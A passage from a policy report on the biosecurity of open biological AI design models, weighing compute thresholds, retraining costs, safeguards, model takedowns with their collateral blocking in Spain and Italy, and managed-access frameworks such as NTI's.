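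Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because computation is a poor guide to what a biological model can do. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) compares two protein models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, used 1.38 × 10^23 operations, just above the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, used 2.14 × 10^20, far below it. Rivera thinks that designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures, yet the order would have covered only AlphaFold 3.

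A limit of 10^20 operations would cover both, along with a lot of ordinary university research. It would still miss the smallest models, since Epoch AI found training runs as small as 10^17 operations. Rivera also looked at ProteinGym, a public set of tests in which models predict how mutations affect proteins. Of the 72 models with reported scores, a simple one with only a few parameters came tenth, ahead of much larger protein language models.

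GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says it is an open question how well computation predicts the risk of biological design models. Regulators would therefore have to look at what each model does, which takes much more work than checking how much computation went into it.

### Training the model again

If a hub removed every copy of a model, other scientists might still be able to remake it if they had the training code, the data and some computing power. Epoch AI's database covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers shared the training code for 28% of them and the training data for 46%, while only 23% had open weights. The survey has no figure for how many developers shared both code and data, but developers trained many leading models on large public databases, such as the Protein Data Bank's collection of protein structures.

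Researchers already retrain biological design models for ordinary reasons. ProteinMPNN-noMHC is a version of ProteinMPNN retrained without a certain family of immune-system proteins, so that it could be tested fairly on proteins it had never seen. *Zero-shot design of drug-binding proteins via neural iterative selection−expansion* describes a new protein design model, whose developers retrained an existing one, LigandMPNN, for comparison. LigandMPNN's original developers needed only one data-centre processor to train it, according to *Atomic context-conditioned protein sequence design using LigandMPNN*.

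Rebuilding larger models takes more effort, but scientists have done that too. OpenFold is an open recreation of AlphaFold 2, and other groups later rebuilt AlphaFold 3.

Moulange and colleagues put the cost of training RoseTTAFold at about $10,000, based on the $1,267 a month that Google Cloud charged for one V100 in September 2023. A laboratory training a similar model would probably need more than one attempt. If it needed three full runs and paid an experienced researcher $10,000 a month for six months, it would spend roughly $90,000, with $30,000 going to computing and $60,000 to the researcher. If the project needed twice as many runs and took twice as long, the total would be $180,000.

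The salary and the number of runs are guesses, and the estimate assumes that the code and data are public and ready to use. But many research grants could cover even the higher figure, most of which is salary.

The enzyme model could be harder to rebuild if the university group had fine-tuned it on unpublished laboratory measurements. Another laboratory could repeat the training on public proteins, but would have to redo the measurements or do without them. Whether removing a file also removes the capability therefore depends a lot on where the training data came from.

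A rebuilt model would also get past most checks based on a shared blocklist. Its weights would differ from the original's, so neither a hash nor a comparison of weights would link the two. Comparing their answers might not help much either, because two good models for the same task should often agree, so the hub could hardly tell a rebuilt model from a competing one.

The people most likely to rebuild a removed model are honest scientists who relied on it. If a hub removed an enzyme model without explanation, another laboratory might spend six months recreating it and then publish it, so the hub should explain the removal soon afterwards.

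If a model were removed, people would at least need months and machine learning experience to recreate it, rather than seconds to download it. AI may shorten that work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, expects frontier systems to get better at using published papers and open software to imitate parts of restricted tools (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

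### Leaving dangerous data out

Some developers try to make open weights safer by excluding hazardous data, such as the sequences of certain viruses, from training. This can work at first. Rivera describes two models trained this way. Both performed almost as well in general, and one became much worse at a task involving viral proteins.

Fine-tuning has since partly restored some capabilities that developers had tried to exclude this way. Rivera therefore considers data exclusion effective only if the developer also controls access to the weights. Anyone can download the models discussed here, so data exclusion is a weak safeguard for them.

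### How many tools have safeguards?

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models in a database it compiled for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, which the database includes because they can also help with biology. Among the other models, 1.4% had safeguards, or about 17 models, judging by the published percentages. An earlier survey of more than 360 models, in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards in fewer than 3%, although the most capable models tended to have more.

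These figures may make developers look more careless than they are. Software did most of the reading for the larger survey. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard it reported but reviewed only 72 models fully by hand, so the software could have missed safeguards in the others. Many models may also not need safeguards, such as one that predicts whether an enzyme works in cold water, which is probably harmless.

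More worryingly, only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, so nobody can say which of the rest are harmless.

Nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards filtered requests or answers during use, but only 6% of the biology-specific models with safeguards did, which is apparently one model. People usually tell a language model what they want in words, which may reveal a harmful purpose. Someone using ProteinMPNN enters a protein structure and gets back an amino acid sequence, which reveals much less about their purpose. And once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer can't make them keep a filter.

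RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined how risky the tools were. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that their search found 1,107 tools from 76 countries, while Zakaria's presentation of the project, *Global Risk Index* (2026), puts the number at 1,131. The team chose 57 advanced tools for detailed assessment.

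RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. The study found no correlation between how useful a tool's capabilities were for misuse and how easy the tool was to get, so developers do not seem to have been withholding the riskier ones.

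The 61.5% figure is based on only 13 tools, so one more or one fewer open tool among them would change it by almost eight percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the rating as reflecting both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. If so, open tools were more likely to be rated Red, and the share of Red tools that are open is weaker evidence of how developers treat dangerous capabilities. The 57 tools were also among the most advanced, so their ratings don't establish that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

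### Who would a regulator have to deal with?

A government that wants to restrict frontier language models can start with a few companies. Biological models come from many more developers, most of them at universities. Even the 57 tools RAND Europe assessed came from 24 countries. Moulange and colleagues point out that regulators would struggle to keep track of so many developers, and that some could work wherever the rules were weakest.

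A few hubs can carry models from hundreds of laboratories, which is an argument for acting through the hubs. RAND is building an observatory that will look for new biological tools and assess them continuously, which could give the hubs the expert warnings they need. RAND plans to publish summaries but reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users, so a government would have to pass each warning on to the hub.

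US law is also unclear. Moulange and colleagues note that Commerce Department export rules exempt most publicly posted software and, generally, "fundamental research". They could not say how the rules apply to biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was more confident, arguing that the department has significant authority to restrict software and data that pose biosecurity risks. It suggested that narrow controls might be justified in future. An export rule would work best before publication, when there is still only one copy to control.

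### The case for worrying less

The largest biological models are much easier to restrict than ProteinMPNN. A training run of 10^24 operations is about 2,700 times the size of RoseTTAFold's and would cost $27 million at the same price per operation. Epoch AI puts the cost in the "high millions", presumably because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Few university groups could afford such a run, and most people would have to rent computing power just to use the resulting model. If the most dangerous capabilities require models of this size, those models will be nearly as hard to rebuild as large language models.

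Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data hold back progress in biological AI more than computing power does. Public databases contain huge numbers of sequences, but there are far fewer measurements of what each one does in a living organism. A model can't easily learn what makes a disease dangerous if few laboratories have measured it and some of the results are private.

Someone has to turn the model's output into a real molecule. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer is not itself a hazard, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory testing. Rivera accepts that this is true today but expects better models to reduce the testing. Most people who do this work order the DNA they need from specialist companies, so Rivera wants those companies to screen orders and to keep updating their methods as new designs appear.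 A company can refuse a suspicious order however the customer got the model, whether from a hub, from a colleague or as a seven-megabyte attachment.

Experts disagree about how much current models would add to what a skilled attacker can already do. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that the models had limited ability to predict how a microbe causes disease. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but she was more worried about open biological tools and data than about those that companies keep private.

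Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general-purpose AI has already raised the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives them some support, citing controlled studies and new tests suggesting that AI systems can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone. Larger studies are still needed to confirm this, according to the report. But this evidence concerns advice from chatbots, so it doesn't settle how dangerous a protein model's designs are. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no published test of how much biological design models would help someone make a weapon.

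The disagreement matters for takedowns because the people who could use a dangerous model differ so much. Moulange and colleagues expect the first misuse to come from capable, well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes. A government could pay for the rebuild estimated above many times over, so a takedown would hardly slow it. A person with no laboratory experience could download the file but would have little idea what to do with the results. Removing the file would most hinder someone in between, such as a skilled biologist who knows little about machine learning and has no colleague to ask for a copy. Probably very few such people would want to cause a catastrophe, though the number is hard to estimate.

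AI agents could make that group larger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, language models can already choose and operate several biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. The developer of a closed language model could notice and refuse an attacker's requests, but an attacker using an open-weight model would not face that obstacle.

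## What would restrictions cost legitimate science?

Taking a dangerous model offline also takes it away from scientists who use it for ordinary research. That loss may be small if a company removes only that model. But companies that cannot single out one target can block much else along with it, as happened when football leagues in Spain and Italy had pirate streams blocked.

### Half a million domains in Spain

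LaLiga, Spain's top football league, won a court order in December 2024 under which internet providers block IP addresses that carry pirated matches. The blocks began in February 2025. The league can add addresses during a match without going back to a judge, according to Tech Times' *Spain's Parliament Votes to Rein In LaLiga's Mass IP Blockades* (2026).

An IP address is a number that tells the network where to send data. Thousands of unrelated websites may share one, so blocking it can block them all. OONI, a nonprofit that tracks internet censorship, measured this effect in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It compared tests that volunteers ran inside Spain between January and June 2026 with tests from Frankfurt, then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

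It found 554,507 affected domains, or about 6%. A few were pirate sites that LaLiga wanted to block. The others included branches of Amnesty International and UNICEF, the Australian Senate and the climate research group Berkeley Earth. Blocking 4 to 20 addresses for an hour often affected more than 400,000 domains. OONI's counts imply that about a hundred of the 7,441 blocked addresses account for 98% of the affected domains, most of them on Cloudflare's network.

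Hugging Face was among the services affected, according to Mediafax's *Mii de site-uri din Spania dispar de pe internet*, which cites Euronews. A football match could therefore cause a Spanish biologist to lose access to millions of models.

Most providers started blocking shortly before kick-off and stopped soon after the final whistle, so a site might be unreachable for a few hours at a time throughout the season. In March 2026, Movistar left dozens of addresses blocked until the next morning, apparently because of a technical error (Del Valle, 2026, *Movistar’s anti-piracy measures blocking legit streams*).

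LaLiga says OONI's data do not prove that the league caused the outages, according to Mediasat's *Антипіратські ініціативи Ла Ліги заблокували понад 500 тисяч легальних сайтів* (2026). Cloudflare also sponsored part of the research, according to Coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*, although OONI says it worked independently. But outages that followed the match schedule on several providers' networks are hard to explain unless the league caused them.

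Spain's soccer league has a real grievance. Its president told the Associated Press that more than 35% of the piracy of its matches in Spain goes through Cloudflare, despite thousands of formal notices (*Spanish soccer league battles Cloudflare over piracy*, 2026). Cloudflare replies that it cannot remove content it does not host, according to Xataka On.

Owners of blocked sites have had almost no redress. In March 2025, a Barcelona court rejected challenges to the blocks from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a computer security association. In December 2026, the Constitutional Court refused to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked "special constitutional significance", according to a LaLiga statement in Infobae's *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026). It also refused to hear Cloudflare's appeal, without ruling on whether the blocks were lawful (ADSLZone's *El Constitucional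 se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026)). A parliamentary committee voted for reform in April, but the blocks returned with the new season (Camiña's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026)). In practice, the owner of a blocked site can move to another address or wait for the match to end.

### Italy's Piracy Shield and Google Drive

Italy gives copyright owners a faster tool, called Piracy Shield. They enter an IP address or domain name, and access providers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator, checks the request first.

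In February 2024, within weeks of the launch, a request to block one Cloudflare address cut Italians off from more than 40,000 websites for several hours. At the time, the system had no procedure for unblocking anything.

On October 19, 2024, a copyright owner entered a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files into Italy's anti-piracy blocking system. Fixing the block took at least three hours, and about 20% of Italians still couldn't reach their files after twelve, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder*. The CCIA, an industry group, gave lower figures of 13.5% for the IP block and a further 3% for the domain block (TorrentFreak's *Tech Industry Urges EU to Halt Italy’s Overreaching Anti-Piracy Measures*). A count of blocked websites would understate the scale of this mistake because the block hit one service with millions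 of users.

AGCOM said Google could have prevented the disruption by cooperating fully against piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk*. Piracy Shield had a list of services it should never block, but this Google domain evidently wasn't on it.

Smaller organisations fared worse. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues checked a leaked copy of the secret blocklist against public lookup tools, then looked for affected sites that had nothing to do with streaming. In June 2025 they found 510 such working sites, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. This is a minimum, since they couldn't classify another 804. Affected domains had stayed on blocked infrastructure for about 320 days on average.

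Since October 2024, the owner of a blocked site has been able to appeal to AGCOM, which has up to five days to lift the block. The owner must first notice the block, then show that nothing illegal is taking place. A Portuguese hosting company lost e-mail contact with its Italian customers and rented a new IP address, unaware that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one.

### Which companies can remove one model and nothing else?

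In Italy's records, blocking IP addresses took offline or disrupted 508 of the 510 unrelated sites. Blocking domain names affected the other two, even though copyright owners had listed about four times as many domains as addresses.

A domain usually belongs to one site, but many sites can share an IP address. When a browser connects to Cloudflare, it sends the site's name, which Cloudflare's server uses to find the right site. An access provider that blocks the address stops the connection before the server can do this, so every site at that address is blocked. IP blocking is more precise when a site has its own address. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined several security blocklists and found that almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain.

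The table ranks the companies from most to least precise, using one enzyme model on Hugging Face as the target.

| Company | Smallest thing it can usually cut off | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | One file | The enzyme model |
| Search engine | One page in its results | An easy way to find the model |
| CDN | One web address, or one site | Fast access to the model, or to the whole hub |
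| Storage host | One customer's storage | Potentially every model the hub keeps there |
| Payment processor | One merchant | No files at first, but the hub loses card payments |
| Registrar, or access provider blocking a domain | One domain | More than 3 million models |
| Access provider blocking an IP address | Everything at that address | The hub and any site that shares its address |

The hub can also correct a mistake more easily than an access provider can. If its staff remove the wrong protein model, they know who uploaded it and can restore it within minutes. An access provider has no relationship with the website it blocks, and the organisation that requested the block often has none either.

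Even against a site that exists mainly to distribute removed models, an access provider should block the domain and leave a shared address alone.

### What do scientists get from open biological models?

Even a takedown that removes only the intended model harms research if scientists use that model. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, shows how large the benefits of an open model can be. Google DeepMind released it in 2021, and by May 2024 the company counted more than 20,000 citations of its AlphaFold research. When its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that October, the Nobel committee said more than two million people in 190 countries had used it.

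Those figures don't show what people would have lost without the weights. Many users only look up a protein in a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures, which DeepMind could have published while keeping the model to itself. But a scientist who has just designed a new enzyme won't find it in the database and needs to run a model.

Enzyme designers also alter the models and combine them with other software. Sumida and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Protein Expression, Stability, and Function with ProteinMPNN*, used an open model to redesign an enzyme that laboratories use to cut proteins, and made versions that were more stable and worked better. A company that runs a model for customers can offer this kind of redesign, but only for the uses it has thought of. Predicted structures can also help vaccine researchers see which parts of a microbe's protein an antibody could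 reach. DeepMind cites work on malaria vaccines as an example.

Published results are harder to replicate when a model is closed. DeepMind published its paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use the model only through a web service with a daily limit. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because they couldn't test the paper's claims properly. DeepMind released the code six months later and offered the weights to academics on request. Even a generous web service can change or close, but a laboratory with the weights can rerun the same version years later.

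Biosecurity researchers need capable models too. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used openly available models to redesign proteins and test the software that DNA companies use to spot dangerous orders. They worked entirely on computers, without making the proteins. The software missed some of the redesigned proteins, and its makers then improved it. Removing the models would have made this test harder, although a small group of defensive researchers could probably get special permission to use them.

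### Researchers in poorer and sanctioned countries

In 2025 DeepMind said AlphaFold had more than three million users, over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. A biologist at a university with little money can download a small model once and run it on an old computer, without a subscription or a reliable internet connection. If access depends on an identity check, that biologist may also have more trouble proving who they are than someone at a famous university.

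GitHub's response to US sanctions shows what can happen when a hub has to sort users by country. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in sanctioned places, including Iran, Syria and Crimea. Developers there lost their private repositories and paid services, some of them without warning. GitHub based the restrictions on users' location, not their nationality or what they were working on. It obtained a US government licence to restore full service in Iran in January 2021.

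People in those places could still use public repositories, so the restrictions hurt private collaboration more than downloads. A rule that prevented Iranians from downloading biological model weights would go further, because they would also lose access to the published science.

Blocking whole countries from downloading a model would mainly hinder legitimate users, though some officials might see it as a benefit because state weapons programmes are among the most likely to misuse a dangerous model. A weapons programme could ask someone abroad to download a small file, while a student in Tehran who wants to study enzymes may not want to take that risk. The exception would be a model so large that the programme needed foreign computers to run it.

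### When most warnings are wrong

A hub with thousands of biological models might use software to flag dangerous ones. If dangerous models are rare, even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms, as with the tests for a listed model's descendants.

Suppose that 5 of 10,000 biological models are hazardous, and that screening software catches all 5 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and no known test for hazardous models is this accurate.

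The software wrongly flags 1% of the 9,995 harmless models, or about 100, along with 5 hazardous ones. Of these roughly 105 flags, about 95% are wrong. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the software would still flag about 10 harmless models along with the 5 hazardous ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The harm to legitimate research depends on how the hub handles flagged models. If it deletes them all, about a hundred research groups needlessly lose their work from the site. If experts review each model first, and each review takes two working days, the work takes 210 days, or about one person's working year. A large hub could afford that, but a dangerous model near the end of the queue could stay online for months.

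Limiting the same software to the 57 advanced tools that RAND Europe assessed would also reduce false flags, to fewer than one on average, but someone would have to pick out the advanced tools first.

### Would a short list avoid the cost?

Advocates of restriction can reply that nobody has to rely on such software. Experts could examine the few models that look most worrying and list perhaps five of them. Hubs would remove those and leave the other 9,995 alone. This would largely avoid overblocking, provided that a trustworthy body runs the list and only hubs act on it.

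The short list could still include important models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software flags 100 harmless models with 200 users each and 5 hazardous ones with 5,000 users each, because the hazardous ones are unusually capable. Deleting only the 5 hazardous models, rather than everything flagged, would spare the 20,000 users of the harmless ones but still affect the 25,000 users of the hazardous ones. Many of those 25,000 might manage with an older model or apply for supervised access, but some projects would stop.

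A short list would also miss new, untested models, models that become dangerous only after fine-tuning or in combination with another tool, and rebuilt versions of listed models. Adding every model related to a listed one would catch some of these, but would gradually bring back the false alarms the short list was meant to avoid.

A research group whose model appeared on the list by mistake might lose collaborators or funding before it won an appeal. Other groups might stop publishing weights to avoid the same risk, and that loss would be hard to measure because unreleased models have no downloads or citations to count.

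## Is it better to withhold weights than to suppress them after release?

Withholding a dangerous model's weights is better than suppressing them after release if the developer recognises the danger in time, because nobody then has to search for copies. Withholding does nothing about models that are already public, and honest users lose a lot if developers apply it too widely.

### Ways to withhold a model

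The strictest form is to release nothing. Many drug companies already treat their models this way, because they regard them as trade secrets.

A biologist with server access can send a protein sequence to the developer's computer and get a prediction back without having the model weights or special hardware.

In a staged release, the developer first publishes a weaker version or only some parts of the model, and adds more if nothing goes wrong. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, has published a small version of its protein model ESM3 for academic research but offers the full range of versions through a server.

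Under managed access, only people the developer has vetted can get the weights or use the model on a server. Developers often combine this with another form of access. For example, anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google DeepMind's server, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

### How the two strategies compare

| | Withholding | Suppression |
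|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The developer and everyone it gives the weights to | Every company that carries a copy, and everyone who has downloaded one |
| When it starts to work | Before the first download | Hours to months after publication |
| If the model turns out to be harmless | The developer can publish it later | The hub can restore it |
| If the model turns out to be dangerous | The developer can tighten or end access | Earlier downloads remain |
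| How long it lasts | Until someone leaks, steals or rebuilds the model | Until someone reposts it, so the search never quite ends |
| Who bears the cost | The developer pays for servers and checks; users wait or go without | Hubs pay for the search; users lose the model, and blocking can hurt bystanders |

The strongest argument for withholding weights is that the developer can reverse the decision by publishing them later. Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, because a developer can't retrieve weights once they are published.

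Withholding weights still delays access to harmless models. If 2 in every 100 biological models were dangerous, and developers held back all 100 for six months to find out which, scientists would lose six months of access to each of the 98 harmless models, or 49 years in total. Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide case by case whether to release weights, based on evidence of safety, but they deal mainly with large general-purpose models. Developers of biological design models need a similar way to identify the few worrying ones.

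### NTI's framework, step by step

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a way to control who can use these tools. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity specialists.

The developer first rates the tool from 1 (very low risk) to 4 (high risk). Carter and Butchello list eight kinds of tool with possible misuses of each, adapted from the risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The university group would look under protein engineering and assess how far the enzyme model could help someone make a toxin or a pathogen more harmful. The rating may go up if the developer trained or tested the model on new laboratory data, if the model can produce working designs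 unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. The enzyme model would probably be rated 1 or 2, even if the group had used its own measurements, because little can be learned about disease from data on dissolving grease.

The rating then determines who gets what.

| Risk level | An example from the framework | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a server |
|---|---|---|---|
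| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A large general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus common in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and tested against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

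Misuse is easier to control when people use a model through a server, because the operator keeps the weights and can look for unusual requests. Even counting each user's requests could reveal odd activity.

The last step is to check the users. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer would verify an e-mail address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must also have a reason for access would have a call with staff or show government identification, and would need publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4, staff would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant, and might contact a colleague who knows about it.

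Carter and Butchello would let people share a level 2 model with others who meet the same conditions, but licences at levels 3 and 4 would forbid sharing. People can break a licence, though, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A developer could instead let approved scientists work with the weights on a protected computer that doesn't allow downloads.

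These checks are much better than the unverified contact forms that Gorwa and Veale called friction theatre, because somebody would look at the answers. They would stop most strangers using invented names but do little against a qualified scientist with a real job and grant who intended harm, although such a person might not like leaving a record.

The rating seems less reliable than the checks. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack access to the expertise needed for a full risk assessment and that nobody has established the best way to assign levels. A group that is eager to publish will be tempted to choose level 1. Funders or journals could ask for a second opinion on any model that deals with pathogens.

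Managed access also takes money and staff that many university groups don't have. The smaller organisations in NTI's case studies mentioned hosting costs and legal fees, and somebody has to keep checking users for years after the student who built the model has left. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms. A US government laboratory could afford to run such a platform, but some foreign scientists might avoid it.

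### Restricting the training data

Withholding a small model's weights may achieve little if the developer publishes the code and training data, since another laboratory could afford to retrain the model.

Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could set separate conditions for code, data and weights. If the developer trained the model on unpublished data, restricting the data also restricts the model. One of their interviewees described biological models as simply a condensed form of their training data.

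Biologists already limit access to some data. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional e-mail address, and users of human genome data usually face stricter conditions. One foundation in the case studies removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins from its datasets before sharing them. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to data and tools from the study that tested DNA companies' screening software. *Science* published that study, so a leading journal will sometimes accept such limits, but many journals and funders still require authors to make everything public.

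Data restrictions can affect models that nobody has built yet, including those from developers who would refuse to withhold weights. They would also support developers who leave hazardous data out of training. They should work best for new measurements of what makes a pathogen dangerous, since these are scarce and expensive to repeat, but vaccine researchers need many of these measurements too. Restrictions can't do much about genomes that have been in public databases for years.

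### How long did AlphaFold 3's restrictions last?

Google DeepMind held back AlphaFold 3's code for six months after publishing its paper on May 8, 2024, but described the method thoroughly from the start. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) says the original article included extensive pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language.

Other groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 rather than wait. By the end of 2024, Baidu's HelixFold-3, the start-up Chai Discovery's Chai-1 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Boltz-1 were available, and ByteDance's Protenix followed in early 2025. MIT News says this "global race" arose because companies could not use AlphaFold 3 commercially. The MIT group also published everything needed to train Boltz-1, which made the next rebuild easier.

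The early rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 were good but not quite as good as the original. Chai-1's developers reported a 77% success rate on one test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*. But AlphaFold 3 was the most accurate model on most tasks in *FoldBench*, an independent set of tests. In July 2025, the company IntelliGen AI used FoldBench to compare its own rebuild, *IntFold* (2025), with the other models. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted how a protein and another molecule fit together.

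| Protein paired with | AlphaFold 3 | Best rebuild from 2024 | IntFold, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another protein | 72.9% | 68.5% (Chai-1) | 72.9% |
| A small molecule | 64.9% | 55.0% (Boltz-1) | 58.5% |
| DNA | 79.2% | 71.0% (Boltz-1) | 74.1% |
| RNA | 62.3% | 56.9% (Boltz-1) | 58.9% |

AlphaFold 3 had a larger lead on antibodies, scoring 47.9% against 37.6% for the basic version of IntFold and 43.2% for an enhanced one. IntelliGen AI had to copy AlphaFold 3's scores from the original benchmark because the licence didn't let it run the model for this purpose. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, published in July 2026, also found AlphaFold 3 generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind.

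Newer open models had probably caught up by then. ByteDance says on Protenix's software page that version 1, from February 2026, beats AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cutoff and model size. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, which it also described as more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* supports such claims for ESMFold2, a later version of Protenix and a third model, OpenDDE, based on antibody tests of all three. Tamarind sells access to biological models and compared its results with published scores for AlphaFold 3. But it was initially sceptical because many earlier claims to have beaten AlphaFold 3 had failed independent testing.

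DeepMind's restrictions thus kept others from having a rough equivalent of AlphaFold 3 for several months, and a full equivalent for about two years. The weights themselves seem to have stayed restricted for longer. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (November 2026), a study of AlphaFold 3 on different computers, was published with its inputs, outputs and code but without the weights, which it describes as available only from DeepMind.

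Rivals may need more than two years to rebuild a model that a developer withholds because it is dangerous. DeepMind's rivals had a detailed description, public training data and paying customers. A developer worried about misuse could keep the method and data private, and fewer laboratories would want to rebuild something that experts had called a weapons risk.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA much sooner. It announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and the file quickly spread through peer-to-peer sharing, according to CyberScoop. One person asked Meta to add a peer-to-peer link to its GitHub page for the model.

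Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had shared a request that called a user's copy an unauthorised distribution and a copyright infringement. Delangue warned people not to upload the weights, and the user's repository went offline. On March 20, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 linked repositories. That figure is not a count of copies, because Meta's complaint also covered pages that only helped people download the model.

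A single takedown letter affected 403 repositories on GitHub, but GitHub couldn't delete the file from the computers of people who were sharing it with one another. In June 2023, two US senators wrote that LLaMA was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The takedowns may have stopped some people from coming across the model by chance, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

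The senators thought Meta's vetting had been minimal. But even with good vetting, the risk of a leak grows with the number of approved users. If each user independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 users and 63% with 1,000. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the risk by having most applicants use the model on a server and giving the weights only to the few who need them.

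AlphaFold 3's weights also went to approved academics, apparently without a leak on the scale of LLaMA's. A huge number of hobbyists wanted a language model on their own computers. Most biologists could use AlphaFold 3's server or one of the open rebuilds, so they had less reason to want a leaked copy. Giving people a good legal alternative may protect withheld weights better than threats do.

### Why withholding makes suppression easier

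A developer that has withheld its weights can prepare for a leak. It can give the major hubs the file's hash in advance, so they can recognise an exact copy at upload. It also knows whom it gave the weights to and can ask them to check their accounts.

Withholding weights also makes the hub's decision easier if they leak, because its staff can remove the copies as unauthorised without judging whether the model is dangerous. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, but Meta's takedown notices worked on GitHub anyway. Meta could hardly have called the copies unauthorised if it had released the same model under an open licence.

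Quick removal matters most when few people have the file. If someone uploads a stolen biological model to a hub and people download it 50 times a day, as in the earlier example, about six people will have it if the hub removes it after three hours. If one person in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance that at least one of the six is dangerous is about 0.06%, compared with 59% after 180 days of open downloads. The hub might also be able to contact all six.

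A well-known model would spread faster. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Here too, the hosting sites could delete the re-uploaded copies but not those on private computers.

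Suppression is therefore useful as a backup for withholding, especially in the first hours after release. The hope of removing a model later is a poor reason to publish one whose safety is in doubt.

### Objections to withholding

Withholding weights gives developers power over science that other people paid for. AlphaFold 3 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that would cost around $20 billion to replace. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* treats the model as an example of the privatisation of science, since DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses it to develop drugs while others face strict licence terms.

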